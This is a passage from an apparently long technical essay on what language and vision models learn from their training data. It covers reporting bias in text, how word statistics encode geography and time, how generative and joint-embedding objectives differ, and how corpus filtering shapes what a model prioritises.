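Facts can be scarce in a corpus because everyone knows them, as well as because few people do. A writer describing a man at a bus stop doesn't mention that he is breathing, because readers already assume it. Writers choose what to mention based on what their readers don't know, what will hold their attention and often what will persuade them. These choices filter the corpus before a developer trains anything on it.

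### Reporting bias

Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), studied the difference between how often things happen and how often people write about them, which they called reporting bias. They counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared nearly four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" about 15 times as often as "was on time". For crashes, they could compare the text with figures for the United States in 2006:

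| Vehicle | Crashes in the year | Mentions of such crashes in web text | Mentions per crash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,300 |

The web text also covers other years and countries, so the last column is only a rough guide, but a plane crash clearly gets thousands of times as much attention as a car crash.

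A program learns odd things if it treats how often something is mentioned as how often it occurs. Knext, which extracts general claims from text, recorded nearly a million mentions of people having eyes, but under 1,600 of people having a spleen. Cyc, a large database of common sense that people entered mostly by hand, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because it contained only famous people from that period.

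Gordon and Van Durme trace part of the bias to a principle of the philosopher Paul Grice, that speakers should say as much as the listener needs and no more. Pencils are usually yellow, so people mention a pencil's colour when it is blue. The rest of the bias comes from what people care about. Reports of forest fires in California give the number of homes destroyed and people killed, even when the numbers are unsurprising, but few give the number of chipmunks killed. A scratch on someone's left arm may be less common than a pregnancy, but it is too trivial to report.

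The bias also varies with the kind of writing. Sports pages cover matches more fully than crimes, and detective fiction does the opposite. People writing to persuade may repeat a claim because it is useful to them. Gordon and Van Durme give the example of the false claim that Barack Obama was born in Kenya, which does not become more reliable by appearing often.

This matters for the argument that corpus frequencies act as an implicit goal. If a network learns things roughly in order of how much they help with prediction, it learns them partly in order of how much people like to write about them. Houses and chipmunk burrows may burn equally often, but the corpus contains far more text about house fires.

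### Predicting what people say and predicting what happens

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, doubts that learning from such a record produces a world model. In a 2025 interview, Patel's *Richard Sutton*, he argued that a world model predicts what will happen, whereas a language model predicts what a person would say. The language model imitates "things that have a model of the world: people". Sutton thinks real knowledge has to be tested against what happens. An animal acts, sees the result, and changes if it expected something else, but a language model in conversation does not change when someone's reply is surprising.

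Patel objected that next-token prediction is a guess followed by a correction. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world does in response.

Patel seems to be right about pretraining. The correct token comes from a document that the network did not write, and often records an event. A network that predicts the final score in a match report, or the last reading in a laboratory notebook, gets a correction that depends on what happened. Sutton's objection is stronger as a point about what the text covers, because these corrections come only from events that somebody chose to write down and never show a network the results of its own actions.

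Sutton also accepts that pretraining is neutral in the sense that it gives a model no goal, because "tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them". He considers this a fault, arguing that without a goal, nothing makes one thing better to say than another. He does not dismiss language models entirely. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he puts them at roughly a quarter of intelligence.

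*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) offers a similar diagnosis but is more specific about when imitation works. People connect words to things by seeing, touching and dealing with other people, which philosophers call grounding. The paper argues that language models have no grounding of their own but borrow the results of people's grounding from the corpus, and that this works for subjects on which the corpus contains enough accurate, consistent and well-distributed examples.

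### Human descriptions as a source of human concepts

The filter may be an advantage for someone who wants an AI system to share human concepts. One commenter on Wentworth's hypothesis about natural abstractions gave the example of pictures with English captions. A system that learns to predict the captions has to sort the pictures into the categories that English speakers use, even if it would not otherwise have found them. Learning to predict a corpus of human writing has the same effect on a much larger scale.

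Wentworth thinks a mind's values affect which natural abstractions it uses but not which ones exist. An alien who watched the Earth but cared about nothing on its surface would probably have no concept of a tree. Wentworth says this indifference has a similar effect to a lack of data. In a corpus, people's indifference causes an actual lack of data, because they don't write about what doesn't interest them. If Wentworth is right, pretraining on text should teach a network mostly the abstractions that people use and leave out natural ones they ignore.

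People do not all think about the world in the same way, however. Another commenter described traditional Polynesian navigators, who steer between two islands by imagining a third and tracking its position against the stars. Western anthropologists struggled to understand this, and the navigators had just as much trouble with maps drawn from above. A network that learns from text will mostly learn the map-based way of thinking about a voyage, because far more people have written about it.

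Human concepts can also change the world a learner has to predict. Wentworth agreed with a commenter that an otherwise unnatural abstraction can become natural if influential people use it. National borders are a plausible example. Many follow no river or mountain range, but they help predict which language people speak and which laws they obey, so a learner would benefit from representing them even if its goals had nothing to do with politics.

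### The colour of a banana

Colour is a good test of whether reporting bias distorts what a model learns, because people agree on the answers. In Google Books, the phrase "green banana" is about 4.3 times as common as "yellow banana", as Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues reported in *The World of an Octopus* (2021). The frequency of such a phrase is proportional to a product:

share of bananas with that colour × chance that a writer mentions the colour

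Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of the bananas people write about are green and the rest are yellow. If writers are 82 times as likely to mention the colour of a green one, "green banana" will appear about 4.3 times as often as "yellow banana". Phrase counts combine how common green bananas are with how often writers mention their colour, so the counts alone can't show whether green bananas are common or just more worth mentioning.

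A perfect predictor would still get the usual colour of bananas right. After "He picked up a", it would make "green banana" more probable than "yellow banana", because writers tend to mention a banana's colour when it is unusual. After "Most bananas are", it would favour "yellow", because someone who writes those words is about to say what is typical. The bias in what people mention causes an error about the world only if a network applies the phrase frequencies from the first context to the second.

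Paik and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate how often 521 common objects appear in each of 11 colours. In Google Books, a colour word came just before the object's name 5.6% of the time for objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, and 20.3% of the time for objects that come in any colour, such as shirts. Reporting bias, the tendency to leave out what readers would assume anyway, predicts this difference.

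They then tested GPT-2 and two models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, that learn to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. The best of them chose the right colour for 43% of the single-colour objects, about the same as choosing the colour that appears most often with the object in Google Books (44%). Overall, the models' answers correlated more strongly with the colour frequencies in the text than with people's ratings. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, was less affected by the bias but still showed some of it.

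In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with models of up to 540 billion parameters. They completed the sentence "It is known that most carrots have the color" with each of the 11 colours, and took the one to which the model gave the highest probability. These are the results for single-colour objects, with and without five worked examples in the prompt (the sizes of the GPT-3 models are estimates):

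| Source of the answer | No examples | Five examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google Books phrase counts | 44% | – |
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 20% | 20% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 40% | 54% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 71% | 82% |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 35% | 53% |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 44% | 73% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 53% | 81% |

With five examples in the prompt, the correlation between PaLM's answers and people's ratings of all 521 objects rose from 0.53 to 0.66 as the model grew, while the correlation with Google Books fell slightly, from 0.62 to 0.60. The researchers examined ten of the largest model's mistakes on single-colour objects and found only one clear error, in which the model called picnic baskets red. The others came from ambiguous questions or the way the dataset was built.

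The improvement with size suggests that this kind of reporting bias is mostly a problem of model capacity. The five examples raised the largest PaLM model's score by 28 points without changing its parameters, so some of its earlier errors were failures to use what it had learned.

It is less clear how the larger models learned the right colours. Phrase counts include only colours that come just before an object's name, so they would miss a longer passage saying that ripe bananas are yellow. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that large models might simply be better at remembering such passages. They also suggest that models may learn that the unusual colours rarely appear with words such as "most". Both explanations depend on the answer being somewhere in the text, so the result may not extend to facts that are harder to find there.

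### Impossible events and unlikely ones

A model of the world should also distinguish what happens often from what happens rarely. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Event knowledge in large language models*, using pairs of sentences that differ only in who does what to whom. Some pairs contrast a plausible event with an impossible one, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". Others contrast it with an unlikely one, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". A model passed if it gave the plausible sentence a higher probability, and people passed if their average rating of that sentence was higher.

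| | Reversal impossible (128 pairs) | Reversal unlikely (129 pairs) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 100% | 95% |
| MPT, 30 billion parameters | 97% | 84% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 93% | 75% |
| GPT-2 | 95% | 74% |
| RoBERTa | 98% | 78% |
| BERT | 95% | 77% |

Reporting bias would produce a gap like this even in a perfect predictor. The probability of a sentence is the chance that someone writes it, which depends on how often the event happens and how much people want to tell others about it. Almost nobody writes about laptops buying teachers. A boy tutoring his nanny makes a better story because it is unusual. Kauf and colleagues say that a model's probabilities need not match people's judgments of plausibility, because its task is to predict words.

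But some of the gap is probably a failure of the models. Their scores were less consistent when synonyms replaced the words of a sentence, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The instructor purchased the computer", than when an active sentence was made passive. Across seven models that predict from left to right, accuracy on unlikely events rose steadily with size, although even the largest, MPT, did not match people. Larger models might close the rest of the gap, but a test that compares sentence probabilities can't separate what a model has learned about events from what it has learned about the things people write about.

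### Maps and dates from word company

Few sentences give a city's latitude, but Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported in 2024 that a linear function could estimate the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures from the activations of Llama 2, a family of open language models. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) asked how much of this information simple counts of which words appear together already contain.

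He reran the test with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. For a name with several words, he took the average. He also tried vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which distinguish between places or people with the same name. The table shows how well a linear function predicted places and years of death that it had not seen:

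| Representation | R² for latitude and longitude | Typical error | R² for year of death | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 and 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Article vectors | 0.79 and 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 and 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 and 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

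Spelling is one of the clues to a place's longitude. The names of places further east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "organising", while the names of places further west have vectors closer to those of American universities.

Much of the information is about countries and centuries. Guessing the average position of a country's places for every place in that country would give an R² of 0.96 or more. Barenholtz removed from Llama 2's activations everything that a linear function could predict from the country. The R² for coordinates then fell to about zero, although what remained still put places within a country in roughly the right order. The map did not extend to a continent that he had left out of the fitting, whichever representation he used.

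Barenholtz does not conclude that language models lack world models. Llama 2 does better than the static vectors, which could be because it has a real map or because it has richer word associations. Reading a property from the activations is not enough to show which explanation is right. Either way, the information in Llama 2 is organised largely around countries, as one would expect if writers' categories shaped it.

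Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why word counts contain maps and calendars in the first place. Training word vectors makes the product of two words' vectors approximate how strongly the words are associated, which is roughly

M = log(how often the two words appear together ÷ how often they would by chance)

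Suppose each of the four seasons has an association of 1 with itself, 0 with the seasons next to it and −1 with the opposite one. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) for spring, summer, autumn and winter have these associations as their dot products, and they place the seasons in order around a circle. The text doesn't have to state that the year is a cycle, as long as the association between two seasons depends only on how far apart they are.

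The same holds for the 12 months. Karkada and colleagues prove that if the association depends only on the time between two months, the vectors consist of waves that repeat once a year, twice a year and so on. If the association fades exponentially, the variance due to the wave that repeats n times a year is proportional to

2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)

where σ is the time over which the association fades, measured in half-years. With σ = 0.5, or three months, the yearly wave has about three times the variance of the half-yearly one. When a model has few dimensions to spare, it does best to keep the slowest wave, which places the months on a circle. For historical years, which don't repeat, the same mathematics gives an open curve. For the 48 contiguous US states, it gives patterns that vary slowly across the map. The researchers found the predicted shapes in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in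 the activations of large language models.

Deleting every count of two months appearing together removed 144 of the 625 million entries in a table for 25,000 words, and the remaining data still produced the circle of months. Many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often near "December" and "beach" near "August", and such words are enough to put the months in order. A variable that affects many words has a large effect on the table as a whole, so a model with limited capacity will represent it even if the most direct evidence is missing.

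The proofs apply to word vectors, but language models can also use context. For example, "May" is ambiguous on its own, but its representation moves into place among the other months as the network processes a prompt that makes the meaning clear.

### Unstated facts that leave traces

The example of the months shows that a corpus can contain a fact without any sentence stating it. Gordon and Van Durme describe several kinds of sentence that reveal what writers take for granted. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people usually have two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. "The tree had no branches" would be a strange thing to write if trees normally had none. Descriptions of ordinary actions also contain information. If people put kettles into cupboards but never cupboards into kettles, a learner can work out that cupboards are larger.

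Gordon and Van Durme also list facts that they think nobody states, such as that solid objects persist over time and that people can't grab things that are out of reach. These facts still shape the text. Characters in stories find their keys where they left them and fetch ladders to reach things, so a network that represents these regularities can predict the stories better. The text contains the information needed to learn them, though a network may need a great deal of text and capacity to do it.

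Other facts leave no trace. Let w be a fact about the world, h everything that writers notice, and x the text they produce. If the fact can affect the text only through the writers, then

I(w; x) ≤ I(w; h)

where I is the mutual information in bits. The text can't reveal more about the fact than the writers took in, and it usually reveals less, because they leave things out. If each reporter describes the number of chipmunks killed in a fire only as "many" or "few", each report contains at most one bit about the number. If no reporter notices them, the reports contain nothing. A model might still estimate the number from the area burnt and an ecologist's count of chipmunks per acre, but only because someone wrote these down.

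If the text contains no information about something, neither a larger network nor more text from the same kind of writers can help a model learn it. Rewriting the corpus to record who made each claim, as LawZero proposes, could help a model discount propaganda, but it could not add what nobody recorded. Machine-generated text, such as a weather station's log, is a partial exception because it doesn't depend on what a person noticed that day, though someone still chose where to put the station and what to measure.

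### What text conveys about the senses

Text written for people records sensory knowledge only in part. People often write that lemons are sour, but they seldom describe the taste further, because readers can remember it. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023 preprint) compared human concepts with those of models trained on language alone or on language and images. The models trained on language alone learned emotion and salience well, but their knowledge of sensation and movement was poor. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison that found the same pattern using two standard collections of human word ratings. The models agreed strongly with people on non-sensory qualities and less well on sensory and motor ones.

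The 2023 preprint suggests that partial access to the senses might be enough for human-like concepts. Text alone also carries some sensory structure, since other studies that *The Grounding Gap* cites found that language models recover aspects of how people perceive colours.

The difference extends to abstract concepts. In property-generation experiments, people asked to list the properties of an abstract noun often mention sensations, feelings and social situations. *The Grounding Gap* repeated two such experiments with 21 language models, including leading ones, and found a large and consistent difference between the models and people. It also found features related to sensation, inner states and social life in the activations of the open Gemma models. These models therefore seem to have learned some of this information from text, even though they don't use it as people do when they describe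 what a word means.

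## What generative and joint-embedding objectives each discard

Writers leave many things out of a corpus, and a network trained on it discards some of what remains. What it discards depends partly on whether it learns to predict the raw data or a learned representation of them. The difference is easiest to see in images, where an important object can cover very few pixels.

### A ball that covers four pixels

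Suppose a generative model has to reconstruct a 64-by-64-pixel picture of a white ball, four pixels in size, in front of a dark, patterned wall. Brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the loss is the squared error summed over all the pixels. If the model leaves out the ball and paints those four pixels black, the loss is 4 × 1² = 4. If it draws the ball perfectly but is wrong by 0.1 on each of the other 4,092 pixels, the loss is 4,092 × 0.1² ≈ 41. A model without the capacity for both therefore gets a lower loss by drawing the wall and leaving out the ball. Omitting the ball adds more to the loss than the wall does only when the wall's error is below about 0.03 per pixel.

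Predicting a later frame is harder still if the ball moves unpredictably. Suppose it is equally likely to be in any of n separate places. As with the car at the fork, the best prediction under squared error is the average, which here is a faint ball of brightness 1/n in each place. Its expected loss is 4(1 − 1/n). With 20 places, the loss is 3.8, only 5% lower than the loss of 4 for a model that has never learned that there is a ball.

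Reconstruction does not distinguish important objects from the rest of the scene, a weakness that Sobal and colleagues (2022) call "object-vanishing" in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes a similar problem in agents that play video games. Each agent saw its game through an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the picture from it. In the shooting game Doom, the autoencoder reproduced the brick patterns on the side walls, which made no difference to the task. The one for a car-racing game failed to reproduce tiles on the road, which did matter. Because these were different games, the example doesn't show one autoencoder giving up tiles for bricks.

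Ha and Schmidhuber thought the problem was unavoidable, because unsupervised learning "cannot, by definition, know what will be useful for the task at hand". They suggested training the autoencoder together with a model that predicts rewards, which would direct it to the relevant parts of the picture. But the autoencoder might then need retraining for every new task.

### Backgrounds that displace the moving object

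A joint-embedding model doesn't have to draw the wall, so the number of pixels in the wall matters much less. However, a wall that never changes is very easy to predict. Sobal, LeCun and colleagues used videos of a single dot moving across a square to test whether this is a problem. The models trained on 1 million videos and received the dot's movement at each step as an action. The researchers then fitted a linear function to read the dot's position from each model's representation.

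They added distracting backgrounds of random noise or photographs. In some videos the background changed every frame, and in others it stayed the same throughout but differed between videos.

| Background | Joint-embedding models | Reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Position recovered | Position recovered |
| New at every frame | Position recovered, even without retuning | Position recovered, but much less well without retuning |
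| Fixed within each video | Position lost | Position recovered up to a noise brightness of 1.5 relative to the dot |

The results with changing backgrounds support LeCun's argument that joint-embedding models can ignore unpredictable detail. But both joint-embedding methods, one of which used VICReg's penalties against collapse, failed with fixed backgrounds, even after the researchers had tuned each method for each background. The reconstruction model had enough capacity for both the dot and the background, so it didn't have to discard either.

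Sobal and colleagues explain the failure with the example of an encoder that copies only a few background pixels into the embedding. These pixels never change within a video, so the prediction error is zero. They vary independently across videos, so VICReg's penalties for constant or correlated components are also zero. The total loss is as low as it can be, even though the embedding contains no information about the dot. A self-driving system trained on dashboard videos might similarly learn the clouds, which are easy to predict, instead of how other drivers behave.

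*H-JEPA* (2026) points out that this argument shows a model can reach zero loss by copying the background, but not that training would prefer that solution. The paper aims to prove the stronger claim without assuming any particular form for the encoder or predictor. It also notes that an object that moves predictably, such as a clock or a fan, is no different from a fixed background for this purpose.

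### Features that are useful only together

In the earlier example with the channel logo and the pedestrian, each feature predicted only its own future. On that assumption, a joint-embedding model ranks features by how predictable each one is. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, show that the ranking breaks down when one feature helps to predict another. They prove that an ideally trained model keeps the set of features S with the largest

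I(S now; S at the next step)

among the sets that exactly fill the embedding, where I is the mutual information.

Suppose a traffic light turns red or green at random at every step, and its colour determines whether a cyclist rides or stops at the next step. The embedding can hold two bits.

| Two features kept | Information about their own next values |
| --- | --- |
| Light and a random flicker | 0 bits |
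| Cyclist and a random flicker | 0 bits |
| Light and cyclist | 1 bit |
| Two fixed marks on a wall, which differ between videos | 2 bits |

The joint-embedding objective rewards encoding the light and the cyclist together, but not either one alone. The embedding could therefore retain the pedestrian's lean if the lean helped predict something else it encodes, such as where the pedestrian will be a second later. The objective still favors the fixed marks, which agrees with Sobal and colleagues' result.

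To test the idea, Levy and colleagues trained small models on collages of two photographs and a light that could be either of two colours. One photograph changed at each step. With probability q, the light's colour determined which one, and otherwise the choice was random. The light's next colour was always unpredictable. As q increased, the researchers could read the current colour more accurately from the embedding.

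In a second experiment, making one of two separate pairs of photographs more predictable made the other pair harder to read from the embedding, even though nothing about that other pair had changed. The embeddings had only three dimensions and the videos were artificial, so these results support the direction of the effects but are little evidence of their size in a large model. An embedding can also lose useful information when that information predicts only something outside the observations. Levy and colleagues cite an experiment by Ayan Pendharkar in which a random visual cue determined which action earned a reward. The reward wasn't part of the training objective, and the embedding contained almost no trace of the cue.

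### Position and other style information

Joint-embedding training on still images tends to discard whatever the designer varies between the two inputs, called views. If the views are tinted differently, for example, it tends to discard colour. Balestriero and LeCun write that designers use prior knowledge of the data to choose views that share the information they hope to capture. This shared information is often called content, and whatever differs between the views is called style.

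A simple probabilistic model explains why joint-embedding methods tend to lose style. Let each picture have a centre y in the embedding space, and let z be the code for one view x of that picture. Each code lies near its centre, at a distance that represents the style. Apart from a term for random noise in the code, a generative model of the views is trained to raise

log p(x | z) + log p(z | y)

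The first term is high if the view can be reconstructed from its code, so it rewards codes that contain style. The second falls as the code moves away from the centre. Joint-embedding training keeps something like the second term, because it pulls the codes of the two views together. It replaces the first with a penalty against collapse, which depends on how spread out the codes of different pictures are. Neither term rewards style, and the loss is lowest when both views have exactly the same code.

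Suppose a program shifts a picture of a ball so that the ball is on the left in one view and on the right in the other. The code shared by both views can record that there is a ball, but not where it is. Someone sorting pictures by subject doesn't need that information, but a robot that has to pick up the ball does.

The argument assumes that the predictor has no information about how the views differ. In LeCun's image model, the predictor receives the position of the missing block, and in the moving-dot experiment it received the action. Position then helps prediction rather than hindering it. Levy and colleagues found that such extra information can have mixed effects. When they gave the predictor one photograph directly, the embedding usually contained more about the photograph it helped predict, but less about one of the others.

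### When each objective does better

Several studies have compared the two objectives in settings simple enough to show what each learns first. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (2024), Balestriero and LeCun split the information in small photographs into directions, according to how much the photographs vary along each. They trained one classifier on the directions with the most variation and another on those with the least. The features most useful for recognising objects were in the low-variance directions. A network trained to reconstruct pictures learns the high-variance directions first and reaches the rest only if training lasts long enough. This would explain why such networks keep getting better at recognition long after their reconstructions look good.

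*How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features* (Littwin, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) compares how joint-embedding networks and masked autoencoders, which reconstruct hidden parts of the input, learn over time. It uses deep linear networks, whose training can be analysed mathematically. It finds that joint-embedding networks favour features with a high regression coefficient, meaning the covariance between the context and the target divided by the variance of the context.

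Suppose two features both have a covariance of 1 between context and target, but one has a variance of 1.25 and the other a variance of 10. Dividing covariance by variance gives regression coefficients of 0.8 and 0.1. The second feature is mostly noise, and a joint-embedding network learns the first one sooner. The regression coefficient has little effect on which feature a masked autoencoder learns first. The joint-embedding network's bias toward the first feature is much weaker when the network is shallow, so it comes from the encoder's depth as well as the objective.

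The proofs by Van Assel and colleagues also give the exact threshold at which each objective keeps the important features. If a feature has variance a and the designer's random alterations add variance t to it, the two objectives rank it by

joint embedding: a / (a + t)

reconstruction: a / √(a + t)

The first score depends only on the relative size of the alteration, whereas the second also rises with the size of the feature. Consider one important feature with a variance of 1, to which the ordinary alterations add 0.5. An irrelevant feature has variance g, and the designer adds noise to it with variance α²g. To keep the important feature instead of the irrelevant one, α² must exceed the following values:

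| Variance of the irrelevant feature (g) | Joint embedding | Reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | No extra noise needed |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 14 |

In this example, reconstruction is preferable when the irrelevant feature has less variance than the important one, and joint embedding is preferable when the irrelevant feature has more. With labelled data, extra examples can make up for alterations that fall short of the threshold, because the network sees many noisy versions of things with the same label.

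The wall behind the ball is a large irrelevant feature, so joint embedding has the advantage, but only if the designer's alterations change the wall. In a video with a fixed background, nothing changes the wall, so joint embedding loses this advantage.

Van Assel and colleagues also tested larger networks on photographs with increasing amounts of blur, noise or pixelation. They measured how accurately a linear classifier could recognise the subject from each network's representation:

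| Network | Objective | Pixelation, mildest to worst | Gaussian noise, mildest to worst | Average relative drop, including zoom blur |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINO | Joint embedding | 68.7% to 60.2% | 67.6% to 59.0% | 10.5% |
| BYOL | Joint embedding | 66.7% to 58.7% | 67.2% to 56.4% | 12.4% |
| MAE | Reconstruction | 64.9% to 46.8% | 61.6% to 44.8% | 25.1% |

The results agree with the theory, but they come from a task that suits joint embedding, because recognising the subject of a photograph rarely requires the position or exact appearance of anything in it. Reconstruction networks also usually need further training to do well at recognition, and fitting a linear classifier to their features doesn't provide it.

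Some kinds of reconstruction handle noise better than others. *The hidden advantage of mask resampling* (2026) analyses linear networks trained on data that contains one hidden pattern, where some measurements are noisier than others. Networks that reconstruct the whole input fail to recover the pattern however many examples they have per input dimension, but networks that predict masked parts from visible ones recover it once they have enough. This is probably because independent noise in one measurement can't be predicted from the others, so learning it doesn't help. Next-token prediction resembles masked prediction, because the network doesn't see the token it has to predict.

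### Video games and control tasks

*MotionJEPA* (Karmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested joint-embedding models on simple games, including a version of Pong with a moving ball, two bats that the player controls and a score that rarely changes. The researchers trained separate networks to read each item from the embedding. An error of 0 is a perfect reading, and an error of 1 is no better than always guessing the average.

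| Model | Ball | Bats | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained network | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.115 |
| LeWorldModel, default settings | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 |
| LeWorldModel, tuned | 0.163 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| SMWM | 1.001 | 0.002 | 1.002 |
| MotionJEPA | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

LeWorldModel prevents collapse with LeJEPA's Gaussian penalty. With default settings, its embeddings kept the game's score but lost everything that moved. An untrained network preserved far more about the ball, so training had removed information the network started with. SMWM uses inverse dynamics, predicting the player's action from two successive embeddings, and it kept only what the player controls. Sobal and colleagues had found the same limitation earlier, when they added dots that the agent didn't control.

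The state of the Pong game, excluding speeds, consists of six numbers, and the embedding had 192, so lack of space can't explain why LeWorldModel discarded information about the ball. In the frequency argument about language models, by contrast, a larger network eventually has room for less useful facts. A joint-embedding model can fill its spare dimensions with different functions of the same slow feature, and the prediction loss doesn't penalize this. Tuning helped a great deal in Pong, but in a golf game the tuned LeWorldModel still had an error of 0.909 on the ball.

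MotionJEPA subtracts each frame from the next and has a second encoder embed the difference. The embeddings of the two frames must predict the embedding of the difference, so they have to contain whatever changed. MotionJEPA recovered all the items in all three games with errors below 0.1, and improved planning in four control tasks with fixed distracting backgrounds. The weights on its two penalties set the balance between still and moving things. With no weight on the motion penalty, it behaves much like LeWorldModel.

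Speed can also be missing simply because a single frame shows where a pendulum is but not how fast it is swinging. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) studies joint-embedding models that encode one frame at a time, using a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart. Its proposed model, TI-JEPA, closed a substantial part of the planning gap between a model without memory and one given the true speed. Reconstructing single frames would not require an autoencoder to record speed either, so this problem comes from the input, not the choice between the two objectives.

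Most of these newer experiments compare joint-embedding models with one another, so they don't show whether a generative model of similar size would control the same systems better. Sobal and colleagues' moving-dot test compares the two kinds of model, but in a very simple scene.

### A representation target for language models

Language has no obvious equivalent of two crops of one picture. LLM-JEPA, by Huang, LeCun and Balestriero, trains on pairs of text and code that express the same thing, and brings their embeddings together. Whoever chooses the pairs decides what counts as the same thing. Teoh and colleagues object that people have to prepare these pairs, so the method doesn't extend to ordinary text.

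Teoh and colleagues' next-latent prediction method, NextLat, needs no pairs. Besides predicting the next token, the transformer uses a small extra network to predict its own next final vector, h. Training adds two losses to the log loss. One measures the distance between the predicted vector and the actual next vector. Training holds the actual vector fixed here, so it can't reduce the loss by moving the target towards the prediction. The other is the KL divergence between the token probabilities implied by the actual vector and those implied by the predicted one.

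Developers can discard the small network after training. Unlike the designs LeCun favours, NextLat still has to predict every token, which prevents collapse. Its additional loss puts little pressure on the transformer to drop unpredictable word choices, because the small network receives the actual word. The loss instead discourages the transformer from storing in a vector anything that it has just looked up in earlier text and that the previous vector lacked, which pushes it towards a belief state.

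All the networks below were trained for six passes through the random Manhattan routes from Vafa and colleagues. The last two were also trained to predict up to eight steps further ahead.

| Training | Valid routes | Valid routes with frequent detours | Compression | Effective dimensions of h |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next token | 97.0% | 85.0% | 0.65 | 160 |
| Several tokens | 98.1% | 95.0% | 0.64 | 58 |
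| NextLat | 98.7% | 95.0% | 0.71 | 53 |

NextLat did best on compression, which measures whether a model treats two routes to the same intersection alike, but predicting several tokens handled detours just as well. Ordinary next-token training also improved with more training. Vafa and colleagues' network had a compression score of 0.50 after one pass through the training data, so additional training may have helped more than the new objective did.

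The gains were larger on problems that require planning. In Countdown, a network has to combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Networks solved 33.1% of the problems with ordinary next-token training. With NextLat, they solved 54.8% when trained to look one step ahead and 58.7% when trained to look eight steps ahead. Networks trained to predict eight further tokens solved 57.3%, so NextLat's advantage over that method was mostly at short range. Networks trained with NextLat also solved nearly all of the puzzles that resemble the building with eight corridors, where networks with ordinary training struggle to choose the first room.

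Results on ordinary text were much closer. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the average log loss in bits, so better predictors have lower perplexity.

| Training | Perplexity on similar text | Accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | Average accuracy on eight tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
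| Next token | 10.52 | 42.07% | 58.82% |
| Several tokens, two further ahead | 11.00 | 43.43% | 58.69% |
| NextLat, one step ahead | 10.83 | 41.08% | 58.79% |
| NextLat, two steps ahead | 10.88 | 43.86% | 59.21% |

The best NextLat model gained 0.4 percentage points on average, an improvement Teoh and colleagues describe as modest and inconsistent across tests. It also predicted the next token slightly worse than a model trained the ordinary way, with a loss about 0.05 bits per token higher. A network of fixed size that uses some of its capacity for a second target can lose a little of what it needs for the first. On this evidence, the second target is worth adding for planning puzzles, but its value for a general language model is still unclear. Teoh and colleagues suggest that larger models might benefit more, but they haven't tested this.

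## How builders' choices of data and weights set priorities

NextLat changes what a network learns by adding a second target, but developers can also do so by changing the training text. In practice, they decide which sources to use, which copies and pages to delete, how to mix what remains, how to split it into tokens and which tokens count in the loss. This differs from Sutskever's description, in which nobody had to decide what to pretrain on because the answer was "everything".

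### What deleting a document does to the loss

Suppose a developer's pipeline deletes some documents and keeps several copies of others. Let x be the opening of a document, y the next token, and k(x, y) the average number of copies the pipeline keeps of documents that begin with x and continue with y. If the raw text has probabilities P, the training set has

P′(y | x) = P(y | x) · k(x, y) / Σ P(y′ | x) · k(x, y′)

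where the sum runs over every possible next token y′. In an invented example, half of all pages headed "How to treat a cold" go on to sell a remedy and half explain viruses. A filter that keeps one sales page in ten and nine explanations in ten leaves a training set in which 90% explain viruses. The log loss is still strictly proper, but its minimum is now at P′. Deleting a document has the same effect as giving its loss a weight of zero.

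### Sources and duplicates

Most public corpora start from Common Crawl, an archive of website snapshots that began in 2007. Others depend on people's preferences. For GPT-2, OpenAI used only web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three karma (net votes). It then used that collection, with Wikipedia and books, to train the classifier that filtered Common Crawl for GPT-3, so Reddit users' votes influenced that corpus too.

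Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe a whole pipeline in unusual detail. They started from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl.

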